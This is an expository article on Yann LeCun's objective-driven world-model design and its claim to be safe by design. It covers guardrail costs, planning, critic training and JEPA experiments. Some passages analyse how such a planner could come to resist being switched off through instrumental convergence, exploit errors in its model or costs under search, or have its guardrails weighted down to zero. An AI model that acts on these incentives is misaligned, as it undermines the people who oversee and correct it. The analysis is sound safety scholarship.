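# Objective-driven world-model architectures and the claim that they are safe by design

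## Planning agents and the claim of safety by design

Objective-driven AI is a proposed design in which an agent chooses its actions by predicting their results and searching for those that score best against a stated objective. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that is developing such systems. LeCun claims that the design can reach a level of intelligence that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot. He also claims that it is safer, because designers can write limits on behaviour into the objective itself, whereas an LLM behaves acceptably only because of extra training. Either claim could be true without the other, so evidence that planning agents can become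 more intelligent than LLMs does little to show that they are safer.

### Two ways to build an agent

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in observations and puts out actions. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) sorts agents by how they choose actions. In some, a trained network maps a description of the world's present state directly to an action, without simulating what the action will bring about. LeCun places agents built on LLMs in this group. Others plan using a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes after an action. They simulate sequences of actions with this model, then act on one whose predicted result is good.

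The slide labels the direct mapping System 1 and the search System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast and slow thinking. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper that set out the whole design, had called them Mode-1 and Mode-2. Plainer names are "reactive policy" and "deliberate planning".

LeCun points out that a system learning to drive by trial and error may need thousands of trials to find out that taking a bend too fast ends badly, while a person who understands roughly how objects move can foresee the skid and slow down the first time. Planning from predictions is also attractive for safety. If a planner rejects the fast approach, it does so because a function gave a bad score to a predicted skid, and an engineer can in principle inspect that function.

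The division is less clean than the slide makes it look. Some LLM systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun grants that this is "a very primitive form" of search. His own architecture also combines planning with reactive behaviour. Because planning is slow, the agent in the 2022 design trains reactive policies to imitate the planner's choices.

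A planner compares predicted results using a cost, a number that a function assigns to a state of the world, with lower being better. LeCun calls the total cost "energy" and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort. The task cost measures how far the assigned task is from completion. Guardrail costs penalize or forbid unsafe states anywhere along the planned path, and the safety claim depends on them.

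In the 2022 paper, the agent's basic drives are hardwired in a module called the intrinsic cost, which training does not change. A trainable module, the critic, predicts future intrinsic cost so that the planner does not have to simulate everything. An executive module, the configurator, sets up the other modules for the task at hand, including the weights of the various costs. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and does not specify how it breaks a complex task into subgoals. This is reasonable to leave open in a position paper, but it means that the least developed module also sets the cost weights.

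An encoder network turns each observation into a latent representation (also called an embedding), which is a vector of numbers, and the world model predicts the next vector rather than pictures or words. LeCun calls a world model trained this way a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. His reason for this design is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, and a model wastes effort trying to predict it. LeCun and Manyika compare this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure well because it ignores the position and speed of every molecule. A good representation discards unpredictable detail and keeps what matters for prediction. The cost functions have to work from these vectors too, and no engineer decides what each number in them represents.

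Two general worries about optimizing systems apply to such a design. The first is the specification problem, the difficulty of writing an objective whose optimum is what its designers want. For example, LeCun suggests hardwiring a drive that lowers the agent's cost when it perceives joy in nearby humans, as a source of empathy. An agent could lower that cost by comforting people, but it could also lower it, possibly by the same amount, by avoiding anyone who is unhappy.

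Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals favour the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Hinton offered a popular version in August 2025, saying that a superintelligent AI will have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control (Fortune, 2025). The thesis does not depend on the AI having desires. If a planner is built only to minimise unfinished work, plans in which somebody switches it off score worse because they leave more work unfinished.

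### From optimal control to AMI Labs

Little of this is new, as LeCun acknowledges. Optimal control is the branch of engineering that computes the best inputs to a machine or process from a mathematical model of how it responds. In his paper of 27 June 2022, LeCun dates the use of predictive models in this field to the 1950s, and in his 2026 slides he singles out the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure of 1962. In the modern method, called model-predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, takes the first step, then plans again. By the early 1990s, researchers were training neural networks to serve as the model. LeCun presents his paper as a proposal for assembling mostly existing ideas into a consistent whole, and lists that assembly and a hierarchical version of JEPA among its main original contributions.

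How much this ancestry helps the safety claim depends on what has changed since. *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), describes planning with a world model as "identical to Model Predictive Control" (MPC). LeCun's 2022 paper is more careful and notes that the world model and the cost function in his architecture are learned. An engineer who controls a chemical reactor with MPC usually knows what every variable in the model means and can set a limit on temperature directly. With a learned model and a learned encoder, designers have to establish again what the variables mean and whether a limit on them restricts the intended quantity.

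Over the following years, LeCun promoted the proposal to a wider public while criticizing both LLMs and the people most alarmed by AI. In *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, Kahn (2023) reported from Paris in June 2023 that LeCun dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. By his Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun was calling the design "objective-driven AI", and in the lecture's subtitle he promised systems that are "steerable and safe".

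In November 2025, after twelve years at Meta, LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first round. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions as co-leaders. A wiki entry, AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Yann LeCun AMI Labs*, dates the announcement to 9 March 2026 and puts the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion, but it is a weak source for both figures. LeCun is executive chairman. His co-founder Alexandre LeBrun had started Wit.ai, which Facebook bought, and also leads Nabla, a French maker of software for doctors that became AMI's first partner.

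Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs has raised money from investors but has not yet produced anything outsiders could use to test the safety claim. According to the Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company will remain a research organisation, with no saleable product expected for around five years. In *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a September 2026 TechCrunch report, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, describes a "research and building phase" and declines to discuss product plans. But the company's long-term aim, according to LeCun's Brown slides, is to become the main provider of intelligent systems, and its target sectors range from healthcare to defense.

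LeCun is not the only one who wants agents that plan with world models. In November 2026, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, an open-source world model that predicts in video what may follow an action. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the model predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the observed outputs from it. LeCun's design omits the reconstruction step. The questions about costs and search arise for any agent that plans with a world model of either kind.

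### How LeCun words the claim

The abstract of LeCun's 2022 position paper does not mention safety, but the paper contains the idea on which the later claim of safety by design depends. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also warns that the basic drives, which include "cost terms that implement safety guardrails", might become hard to control if the configurator could reweight the intrinsic cost in complicated ways.

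LeCun was using the slogan by 28 March 2024, when his Harvard slides listed what an advanced machine intelligence needs. The last item is that it be "controllable & safe", followed by "By design, not by fine-tuning." A later slide makes a strong claim, defining the guardrail objective as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He repeated the slogan in Paris in February 2025, adding that fine-tuning is the approach used for LLMs, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

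Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun objects that trainers can cover the common questions but never the long tail of unusual ones, where the system suddenly produces nonsense. He is talking about competence, but the same reasoning is probably the best argument for calling objective-driven agents safe by design. Fine-tuning shapes behaviour in the situations that trainers thought to include, whereas the agent evaluates a guardrail cost afresh on every plan it considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. If the cost and the world model are right in those situations too, the agent avoids the harm without having been trained to do so.

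LeCun's most ambitious wording came in August 2025, in reply to Hinton, who had told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep machines permanently subservient will not work and that people should relate to a superintelligent AI more as a child does to its mother. LeCun replied on LinkedIn by 16 August, when Telecomlive's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025) reported the post. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes it at some length. LeCun wrote that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what he himself had been saying for years, which was to build AI systems whose hardwired design lets them act only "towards completing objectives we give them", and only within guardrails.

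TechSpot reports that LeCun considered two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* uses "subservience" for the first. Below these, he wanted many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are near, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared the whole set to the instincts and drives of animals. The press treated the exchange as agreement between Hinton and LeCun. They did agree on empathy, but it is hard to see how they could agree on submission, since Hinton started from the premise that it will fail. LeCun has continued to disagree with that premise. In his conversation with Manyika from early 2026, he says of AI research assistants smarter than their users that "we will still be their boss".

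The company's own language is milder. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence*, its website statement, describes systems that "are controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails". When the funding became public in March 2026, LeCun called the technology "safer and, in a way, more controllable", quoted in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*. This hedged comparison with LLMs could be true of a system that is still not safe.

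LeCun's description of the guardrails also changes over time, though he moves between the versions as if they were equivalent. In 2024 the guardrails are terms in an objective, and the agent looks for actions that minimize the objectives together. In 2025 they determine which actions the system can take at all. In 2026 they are "objectives" that "implement safety constraints". The difference matters because a large enough gain elsewhere in a sum can outweigh one of its terms, but it can't outweigh a constraint.

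### Seven conditions

"Safe by design" can be read as a modest claim or an ambitious one. The modest claim is that the architecture gives designers a definite place to put safety terms, and that those terms affect the agent's choices as it makes them. This seems right whenever the agent is planning, and it is a real difference from fine-tuning. The ambitious claim, expressed by the phrase "ensure safety", is that an agent with its guardrails in place is safe. That is true only if several further conditions hold. The breakdown below is editorial; LeCun does not divide his claim this way.

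1. The cost names the right thing. "Don't run people over" looks within reach of a careful engineer. "Submission to humans" raises the question of which humans, and what the agent should do when they disagree. This is the specification problem in its ordinary form.

2. The agent can read the cost from the latent representation. A guardrail about knives and bystanders needs a vector from which some function can recover the knife and the bystander. The encoder learned to keep what helps prediction, and that may or may not include them. Hardwiring the cost function does not settle the matter if its input is the product of learning.

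3. The form of the objective enforces the guardrail. Here the difference between a penalty and a constraint comes in, along with the question of who sets the weights and whether anyone can prove that a limit will hold.

4. The guardrail holds up under search. A planner looks for low-cost plans, and a plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model or the cost function is wrong about it. The harder the search, the more likely it is to turn up errors of this kind, particularly for plans that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data from which the model learned.

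5. The agent gains no motive to seek power. LeCun's designers would not write such a motive in. Instrumental convergence is the reason to think that one could appear anyway, as a by-product of minimizing almost any cost over a long enough horizon.

6. People can stop the agent and change it. The usual word is corrigibility, the property of not resisting shutdown or correction by the agent's operators. An intrinsic cost closed to outside modification is a defence against tampering. It is also an obstacle for operators who discover that they wrote the wrong cost.

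7. The protection survives distillation, which is the training of a reactive policy to imitate the planner's choices. In the 2022 design, LeCun states, the reactive process makes no use of the world model or of the cost in choosing an action. Whatever safety remains at that point is safety that the policy picked up by imitation, which starts to sound like fine-tuning.

How much each condition matters depends on the machine. For a robot arm in a factory cell, planning a few seconds ahead, the worry about power is remote, and most of the risk lies in what the model perceives and predicts. That worry is much more relevant to the general-purpose assistants with "(super-)human-level intelligence" that LeCun had in mind in 2024. Meeting one condition can also make another matter less. A constraint that held under search could make a bad motive harmless by ruling out the plans that serve it, and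 a reliable way of correcting the agent would make a badly written cost much less serious. Some conditions conflict, because the more firmly designers fix the guardrails against drift, the more they need to have written them correctly the first time.

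## How the architecture chooses an action

How far a guardrail can restrain an agent depends on where it enters the agent's calculations and what else enters with it. LeCun's 2022 paper describes those calculations in enough detail to follow one decision from camera image to movement. The design was a proposal, and no one had yet built the whole agent.

### The modules

The architecture has six modules. Perception estimates the present state of the world from sensor signals. The world model fills in parts of that state that the sensors missed and predicts future states. The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. The cost module contains the intrinsic cost and the critic. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs. The configurator can, for example, prime perception to look for one kind of object in a cluttered drawer.

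LeCun gives the agent only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. Whatever the model has learned about falling objects or moving people is available for every task, but the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the agent can compute how a small change in a module's input would change its output. By chaining these computations backwards from the cost, through the world model, to the actions, the agent can work out, for example, whether turning a steering wheel slightly more would raise or lower the predicted cost.

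### One planning episode

An episode starts when perception encodes the latest observation, x, as a state s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts s[1] from s[0] and a[0], then takes its own prediction and the next action to get s[2], and continues to the end of the plan at s[T]. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the sum of the scores is the cost of the plan:

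F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the actions to lower F, the world model simulates the revised sequence, and the cycle repeats until the actor settles on a low-cost plan. The agent then executes the first action, or the first few, and stores the states and their costs in memory. It discards the rest of the plan and plans again from a new observation, because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, and the new observation corrects them before the agent acts on the later steps.

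LeCun leaves open how the actor should improve a plan. If actions vary smoothly, as steering angles do, the actor can follow the gradient, changing each action in the direction that lowers the cost. This doesn't work for a choice between the left and right branches of a fork, where the actor would need to search through discrete options. He concedes that the optimization "may be very difficult in practice". In *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a paper on speeding up planners of this kind, a standard hierarchical planner starts from 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and puts them through 30 to 90 rounds of gradient improvement. Such planners aren't guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan. The agent acts on the best plan it has found, so it may miss one that is safer and has a lower cost.

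Because the future is uncertain, LeCun wants the world model to predict several outcomes for the same action. The model takes an extra input that represents what the agent doesn't know, such as which way the car ahead will turn. If that input has k possible values at each step, there are k^t possible futures after t steps, which is more than a million for two values and twenty steps. The planner therefore has to sample futures, and it needs a rule for combining their costs. In a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun said that it could plan for the average case or the worst case. This choice matters a great deal for a guardrail. If a collision costs 50 and happens in one future out of a hundred, it adds 0.5 to the plan's average cost but 50 to its worst-case cost. An agent that plans for the average case will accept that risk to avoid a detour that costs more than 0.5.

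### Fixed terms with adjustable weights

In the 2022 paper, the cost of a state s has a hardwired part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC, short for "trainable cost", is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of submodules:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each submodule of the intrinsic cost contributes one drive. In a robot, IC₁ might measure excessive force on the joints, IC₂ a low battery and IC₃ signs of pain in a nearby person. A guardrail would be another submodule. LeCun argues that specifying behaviour this way is simpler than programming it directly, since the designer only has to write the objective. He adds that it is more robust, because an agent with an objective can find a new way to satisfy it when conditions change and a fixed routine might fail.

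The intrinsic submodules are immutable, but the configurator can change their weights. LeCun has it set both the u's and the v's so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. A guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect on any plan, even though its function can't change, so in this version of the design the protection depends on the configurator.

The weights are adjustable for a good reason. LeCun lists wielding dangerous tools among the states that should feel bad to the agent. But a robot needs a knife to chop vegetables, so the configurator has to turn that term down during the cooking and up again afterwards. He sees the danger in this, so he suggests limiting the configurator to simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost and keeping more elaborate adjustments for the critic. Simple reweighting can still switch a guardrail off, however. Designers could set a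 minimum weight for each guardrail, though LeCun's equations contain none. They could also write each guardrail narrowly enough that the configurator would never need to turn it down. The rule he suggested in 2025 against swinging an arm when people are near is closer to this.

It is unclear whether LeCun still wants the configurator to control the intrinsic weights. His slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022), from nearly three months before the paper, list "configurable" as a property of the trainable costs only, and he used the same list at MIT in 2023. He may have meant that the configurator shouldn't change the intrinsic weights, or he may just have been keeping the slide short.

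### A learned part of the objective

The critic estimates costs that would arise after the planner's last simulated step. If a car enters a bend too fast but would crash only after that step, the intrinsic cost of the plan may be low. A good critic would still give the car's state a high cost, because similar states have usually led to trouble.

To train the critic, the agent stores three things in memory for each state: the time τ, the state itself and its intrinsic cost. Later it retrieves a state together with the intrinsic cost that it recorded some interval δ afterwards. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that later cost and the critic's forecast:

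(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

LeCun calls this the simplest scenario and mentions more complex schemes that combine costs from many future times. With a single fixed interval δ, the critic would learn nothing about harms that occur more than δ into the future.

The critic's output is part of C(s), so the agent minimizes a function that it has partly learned. If the critic underestimates a danger, it assigns too low a cost to plans that lead there, and the hardwired terms raise that cost only if the harm falls within the simulated steps. Such errors are to be expected because serious accidents are rare, so the memory will hold few examples of them. The memory also holds states that the world model only simulated, so the world model's mistakes can pass into the critic. The weights may cause errors too, because IC(s) already includes them. A cost that the agent recorded while a guardrail was turned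 down would presumably train the critic to rate the state as harmless.

LeCun also has the critic score progress towards subgoals. He suggests that an agent could acquire a critic submodule by watching experts and inferring what objective their behaviour seems to optimize. Researchers have begun to add similar learned signals to planners. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes work that guides a JEPA planner with estimates of value, on the grounds that a model can predict well without indicating which futures are desirable. Long tasks probably require such signals, but their use means that LeCun's later description of systems hardwired to pursue only the objectives people give them fits the intrinsic part of the sum better than the whole.

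### Guardrails along the predicted path

LeCun's slides of April 2022 have the same modules and planning loop as the paper, but no guardrail costs. The paper mentions guardrails in a remark about the configurator. By the MIT talk of 21 July 2023, LeCun had given them their own place in the diagram, and he defined them the same way at Harvard the following year. He puts the task cost at the end of the predicted sequence, where it measures how far the final state is from the goal, and applies guardrail costs to every predicted state. The Brown slides of 2026 have the same arrangement.

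In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot stands 6 metres from a desk and can move up to 2 metres per step. A person stands close to the straight line between the robot and the desk. The task cost is the robot's distance to the desk, in metres, after three steps. The guardrail cost of a state is zero if the robot is at least 1 metre from the person. Otherwise it is 1 minus their distance apart in metres, so a distance of 0.2 metres gives a cost of 0.8. The total cost is the task cost plus a weight times the sum of the guardrail costs.

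| Candidate | Predicted distance to desk (m) | Predicted gap to person (m) | Task cost | Guardrail costs, summed | Total at weight 10 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 4, 2, 0 | 2.0, 0.2, 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Go around | 4.5, 3, 1 | 2.7, 1.5, 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 6, 6, 6 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

At a weight of 10, the robot chooses to go around. It makes only the first move of that plan before it looks again. If the person has walked off by then, the direct route will be the best option. The guardrail has to cover every step. If it applied only to the final state, the direct route would incur no penalty, because by then the robot is 2 metres past the person.

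With the same guardrail function but a weight of 1, the robot brushes past the person. It goes around only if the weight exceeds 1.25, and that threshold depends on how the designer counts the task cost. The formula in the 2022 paper adds up the whole cost at every step, so the detour's slower progress counts against it three times, and the weight has to exceed about 3.1 before the robot goes around. A firm constraint might work better than a weighted penalty, but that is a separate question.

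A real planner would also shorten the detour. The guardrail adds no penalty for gaps above 1 metre, so the search would tighten the curve until the robot passed the person at almost exactly 1 metre. If the world model overestimates that gap by 20 centimetres, the robot passes at 80 centimetres.

At MIT, LeCun applied the same scheme to conversation. The agent would plan the latent representation of an answer by minimizing a task cost and several guardrail costs, for qualities such as factuality and toxicity. A language model would then turn that representation into words. He claimed that this would remove the need for fine-tuning on human feedback and that minimizing the costs "gives guarantees". Unlike the robot's guardrail, which needs only a distance, a factuality cost needs a function that determines whether a statement is true. That function would almost certainly have to be learned,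 and the guarantee could be no more reliable than the function.

### Planning at several levels

Planning step by step works badly over long periods, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. LeCun proposes a stack of world models, in which the lower levels predict details over short periods and the higher levels predict less detail over longer ones. A driver, for example, can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds, but over an hour can predict only roughly when the car will arrive.

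LeCun's standard example, in both the 2023 and the 2026 slides, is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level starts from a coarse description of the present, "At NYU", and looks for abstract actions that minimize the distance to Paris. The first part of its plan ends at an airport. The lower level takes this predicted state as its goal, so its cost is the distance to the airport. It starts from a more detailed description, in which LeCun is sitting in his office, and finds that he should go down to the street and take a taxi. The choices between Newark and JFK and between taxi and train affect the whole journey, but the agent can decide whether to hail the taxi or call for one once it sees the street. In the 2022 paper, LeCun imagines the same decomposition continuing down to control of the muscles every millisecond.

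LeCun attaches guardrail costs to the predicted states at both levels and says that they "ensure safety at every level". He doesn't specify any for the Paris trip, but a guardrail might rule out a route through a war zone at the upper level and stepping in front of a bus at the lower level. The levels can also conflict. Suppose the upper level picks a flight that leaves in forty minutes, and no taxi can get there in time without speeding. The lower level can then reach its goal only by violating a guardrail, and the outcome depends on the relative weights of the goal and the guardrail. LeCun calls this top-down procedure greedy and would prefer to optimize all levels jointly, so that the cost of speeding could lead the upper level to choose a later flight.

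*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner of this kind on a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, given only a picture of the desired result. A single-level planner that works by reducing the distance to the goal gets stuck on this task, because the arm has to move away from the final position before it can reach it. When the object was a cup, the two-level planner succeeded in 70% of trials and the single-level planner in none. The upper level supplied an intermediate state, and the lower level could steadily reduce the distance to that state.

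*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun coauthored, extended the idea to as many as four levels, each with its own representation. The top level minimizes the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal, and each lower level minimizes its distance from the states that the level above predicted. The planning objectives contain no guardrail or critic. Omitting them is reasonable in a study of hierarchy that uses simulated mazes and blocks, but the safety claim depends on those terms, so the planner provides little evidence about safety. It also plans from the top down, without the joint optimization that LeCun prefers. The agent replans after each new observation, so difficulties at the lower level can change the upper plan, but only after the agent has observed the results.

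The experiments also bear on the idea of a guardrail at every level. Zhang and colleagues found that when a simulated four-legged ant had to cross a maze, the higher levels kept the ant's position but lost much of the detail about its legs. A guardrail against bending a leg too far would therefore have to act at the lowest level, after the higher levels had chosen the route.

LeCun assigns the choice of subgoals to the configurator. In these planners, the upper level's search produces them. *FF-JEPA* (2026) instead trains a network on successful demonstrations to predict the next subgoal directly, without searching over costs at that level. This avoids having to specify the final goal in advance. But without that search, there are no plans to compare using a guardrail cost at the upper level, so any caution in choosing subgoals has to come from the demonstrations.

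### What is left for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a reward that indicates how well it has done. At MIT in 2023 and again in a 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun advised other researchers to abandon it in favour of model-predictive control. He would use it only when a plan turns out differently from what the agent predicted, to correct the critic or the world model.

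This reasoning comes from the 2022 paper. In reinforcement learning the reward usually comes from the environment, so the agent must act to learn how the reward changes. In LeCun's design the intrinsic cost is a known function inside the agent, so the agent can apply it to predicted states before acting. Trial and error is still useful for correcting wrong predictions. If the delivery robot expected a gap of 1.5 metres and its sensors measure 0.9, the world model needs correcting. If the predicted states were right but the cost that followed was higher than the critic had forecast, the critic needs correcting.

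Both repairs leave the intrinsic cost unchanged, as LeCun intends, although changing the critic still changes the total cost that the agent minimizes. Even if every prediction comes true and the costs turn out as forecast, people could still be unhappy with the result. The fault would then lie in the intrinsic cost, and this loop would not detect it.

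## How the world model is trained and how well it plans today

Every cost function in LeCun's design, including the guardrails, applies to states that a world model has predicted. Since 2022, researchers, often including LeCun, have trained several such models and used them for planning. Their results are early evidence of how much of the proposal works.

### Training by prediction

A JEPA consists of two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns the present observation into a vector z[t], and the other turns the next observation into a vector z[t+1]. In many systems the two encoders are one network used twice. The predictor takes z[t] and the action a[t] and outputs a guess, ẑ[t+1]. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared distance between the guess and the encoding of what actually happened:

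L_pred = ‖ẑ[t+1] − z[t+1]‖²

The world model is trained on recordings of observations and actions, with no labels or rewards. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM, one of the simplest models of this kind. They note that the recorded behaviour need not be skilled, as long as it covers what can happen in the environment.

The target z[t+1] in this loss is also the output of a network in training, so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. The easiest target is a constant. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector c, the predictor can output c whatever the action, and the loss is zero. This failure, called representation collapse, makes the model useless for planning because every plan leads to the same predicted state and so has the same cost.

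### Preventing collapse

One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the loss. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a large video model trained this way. The method often works, but it's not clear why. Maes and colleagues point out that it does not, in general, minimize any well-defined objective. An encoder that gives the same output for every input would still have a loss of zero, but training tends not to produce one.

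Another remedy is to penalize collapse explicitly. For each coordinate of the vector, the training program computes the standard deviation σ over a batch of different observations and adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − σ). A constant encoder has σ = 0 in every coordinate and incurs the full penalty. An encoder could avoid this penalty by copying one varying feature into every coordinate, so a second penalty, on covariance, discourages coordinates from varying together. PLDM, a world model built on this idea, has seven loss terms and six weights to tune.

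SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in their 2025 work on LeJEPA, replaces these penalties with a single requirement. Over a batch, the vectors should look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly is hard in a space of 192 dimensions, the size of LeWM's vectors. SIGReg instead projects the vectors onto random directions, 1,024 of them in LeWM, and measures how far the numbers along each direction depart from a bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that is Gaussian along every direction is Gaussian as a whole, so the average over many directions is a reasonable substitute. The full loss is

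L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the batch of vectors and λ is the one weight that needs tuning. On LeWM's main test, success stayed above 80% for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2. It fell sharply at 0.5, where the penalty overwhelmed the prediction loss.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by not training the encoder. DINO-WM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on about 124 million images. Since the encoder is frozen, training can't make the targets easier to predict. But the world model can use only the information that DINOv2 keeps.

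### What the encoder leaves out

LeCun's case for ignoring unpredictable detail has some experimental support. When Maes and colleagues added a loss that made LeWM's vectors reconstruct the image, planning success on their main test fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that reconstruction makes the encoder store visual detail irrelevant to control. Small vectors also make planning much faster.

No one chooses which details the model leaves out. To find out what LeWM's vectors contain, Maes and colleagues trained small networks to recover physical quantities from them. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, the recovered position of the cube correlated with its true position at 0.999. The correlation was 0.16 for the cube's rotation about the vertical axis and 0.21 for the rotation of the robot's hand. A poor record of rotation matters little for a cube, which looks much the same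 after a quarter turn, but it would matter a good deal for a knife.

Preventing total collapse doesn't ensure that an encoder represents the robot. Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change between recordings but stay fixed within each one. An encoder can do well on such data by encoding only the room, which is easy to predict. The vectors for different rooms can still follow a perfect Gaussian distribution, so SIGReg doesn't penalize them. Planning performance on DROID was zero without an additional loss term, which trains a network to infer the robot's action from two successive vectors. The network can do this only if the vectors contain information about the robot's movement.

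This solves the problem for the robot's own motion, but it doesn't specifically train the encoder to represent a person who moves independently of the robot. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a dot moved around four rooms on its own and occasionally jumped to a random place. The higher levels of their model retained the agent's position but not the dot's. They count this as a success, and it was one for the assigned task, because the dot was only a distraction. But a guardrail needs to track objects that move unpredictably and have nothing to do with the task, because one of them could be a child.

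*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that pass the SIGReg test but omit physical information needed for planning, a problem it calls "physical representation laziness". Extra supervision on physical quantities improved both prediction and planning. This approach is practical when engineers know in advance which quantities matter.

### Planning towards a picture

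The training involves no task. Researchers specify one afterwards, usually with a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into a vector z_g, and the planner searches for actions that bring the last predicted state, H steps ahead, close to it:

C = ‖ẑ[H] − z_g‖²

Maes and colleagues search for plans with the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random action sequences, simulates them with the world model and keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It then draws 300 new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats. Their main test is Push-T, a flat simulated world in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. On this test, the planner runs up to 30 rounds per plan, simulating up to 9,000 sequences. Each plan covers five model steps, or 25 environment steps, and the agent carries out the whole plan before it observes the environment again.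 LeCun describes an agent that replans after the first action or the first few, which would let it correct mistakes sooner.

The models learned Push-T from 20,000 expert episodes. Over three training runs, LeWM succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. LeWM produced a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. LeWM also did best at moving a two-jointed arm, but DINO-WM was slightly better at moving the cube. Both other models beat LeWM at the easiest task, going through a door between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect LeWM did worse there because such a simple world can't fill a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud.

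These conditions are favourable because the start and the goal come from the same recording, 25 steps apart, so the goal is always reachable and looks like the training data. The results also depend heavily on the search method. With the same LeWM model and cost function, Push-T success was 96% with the cross-entropy method, 84% with Adam, a common gradient method, and 26% with plain gradient descent. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the agent can follow gradients, but here a method that uses no gradients worked best. That may be specific to LeWM, since Adam did about as well as the cross-entropy method for PLDM.

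### Real robots and recorded roads

*V-JEPA 2* comes closest to the setting LeCun has in mind, because its planner controlled real robots. The team first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on internet video, about a million hours of it by LeCun's count. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID, which included both failures and successes. The planner again used the cross-entropy method to minimize the distance to a picture of the goal, but it replanned after every action. The team used it to make robot arms in two laboratories reach, grasp, and pick up and place objects, without any training in those laboratories.

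Planning with *V-JEPA 2* was also slow, because the model represents each image as a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, and the predictor has to process the whole grid for every simulated step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *AD-E2E-JEPA* that planning with such dense representations can take several minutes.

In *What drives success in physical planning with joint-embedding predictive world models?* (2026), Terver, Yang and colleagues studied which design choices matter for planning. According to Zhu and colleagues, the best configuration in that study used a frozen DINOv3 encoder and optionally trained the predictor on its own multi-step predictions. DINOv3 did better than the V-JEPA 2 encoder, possibly because it represents each part of an image in more detail.

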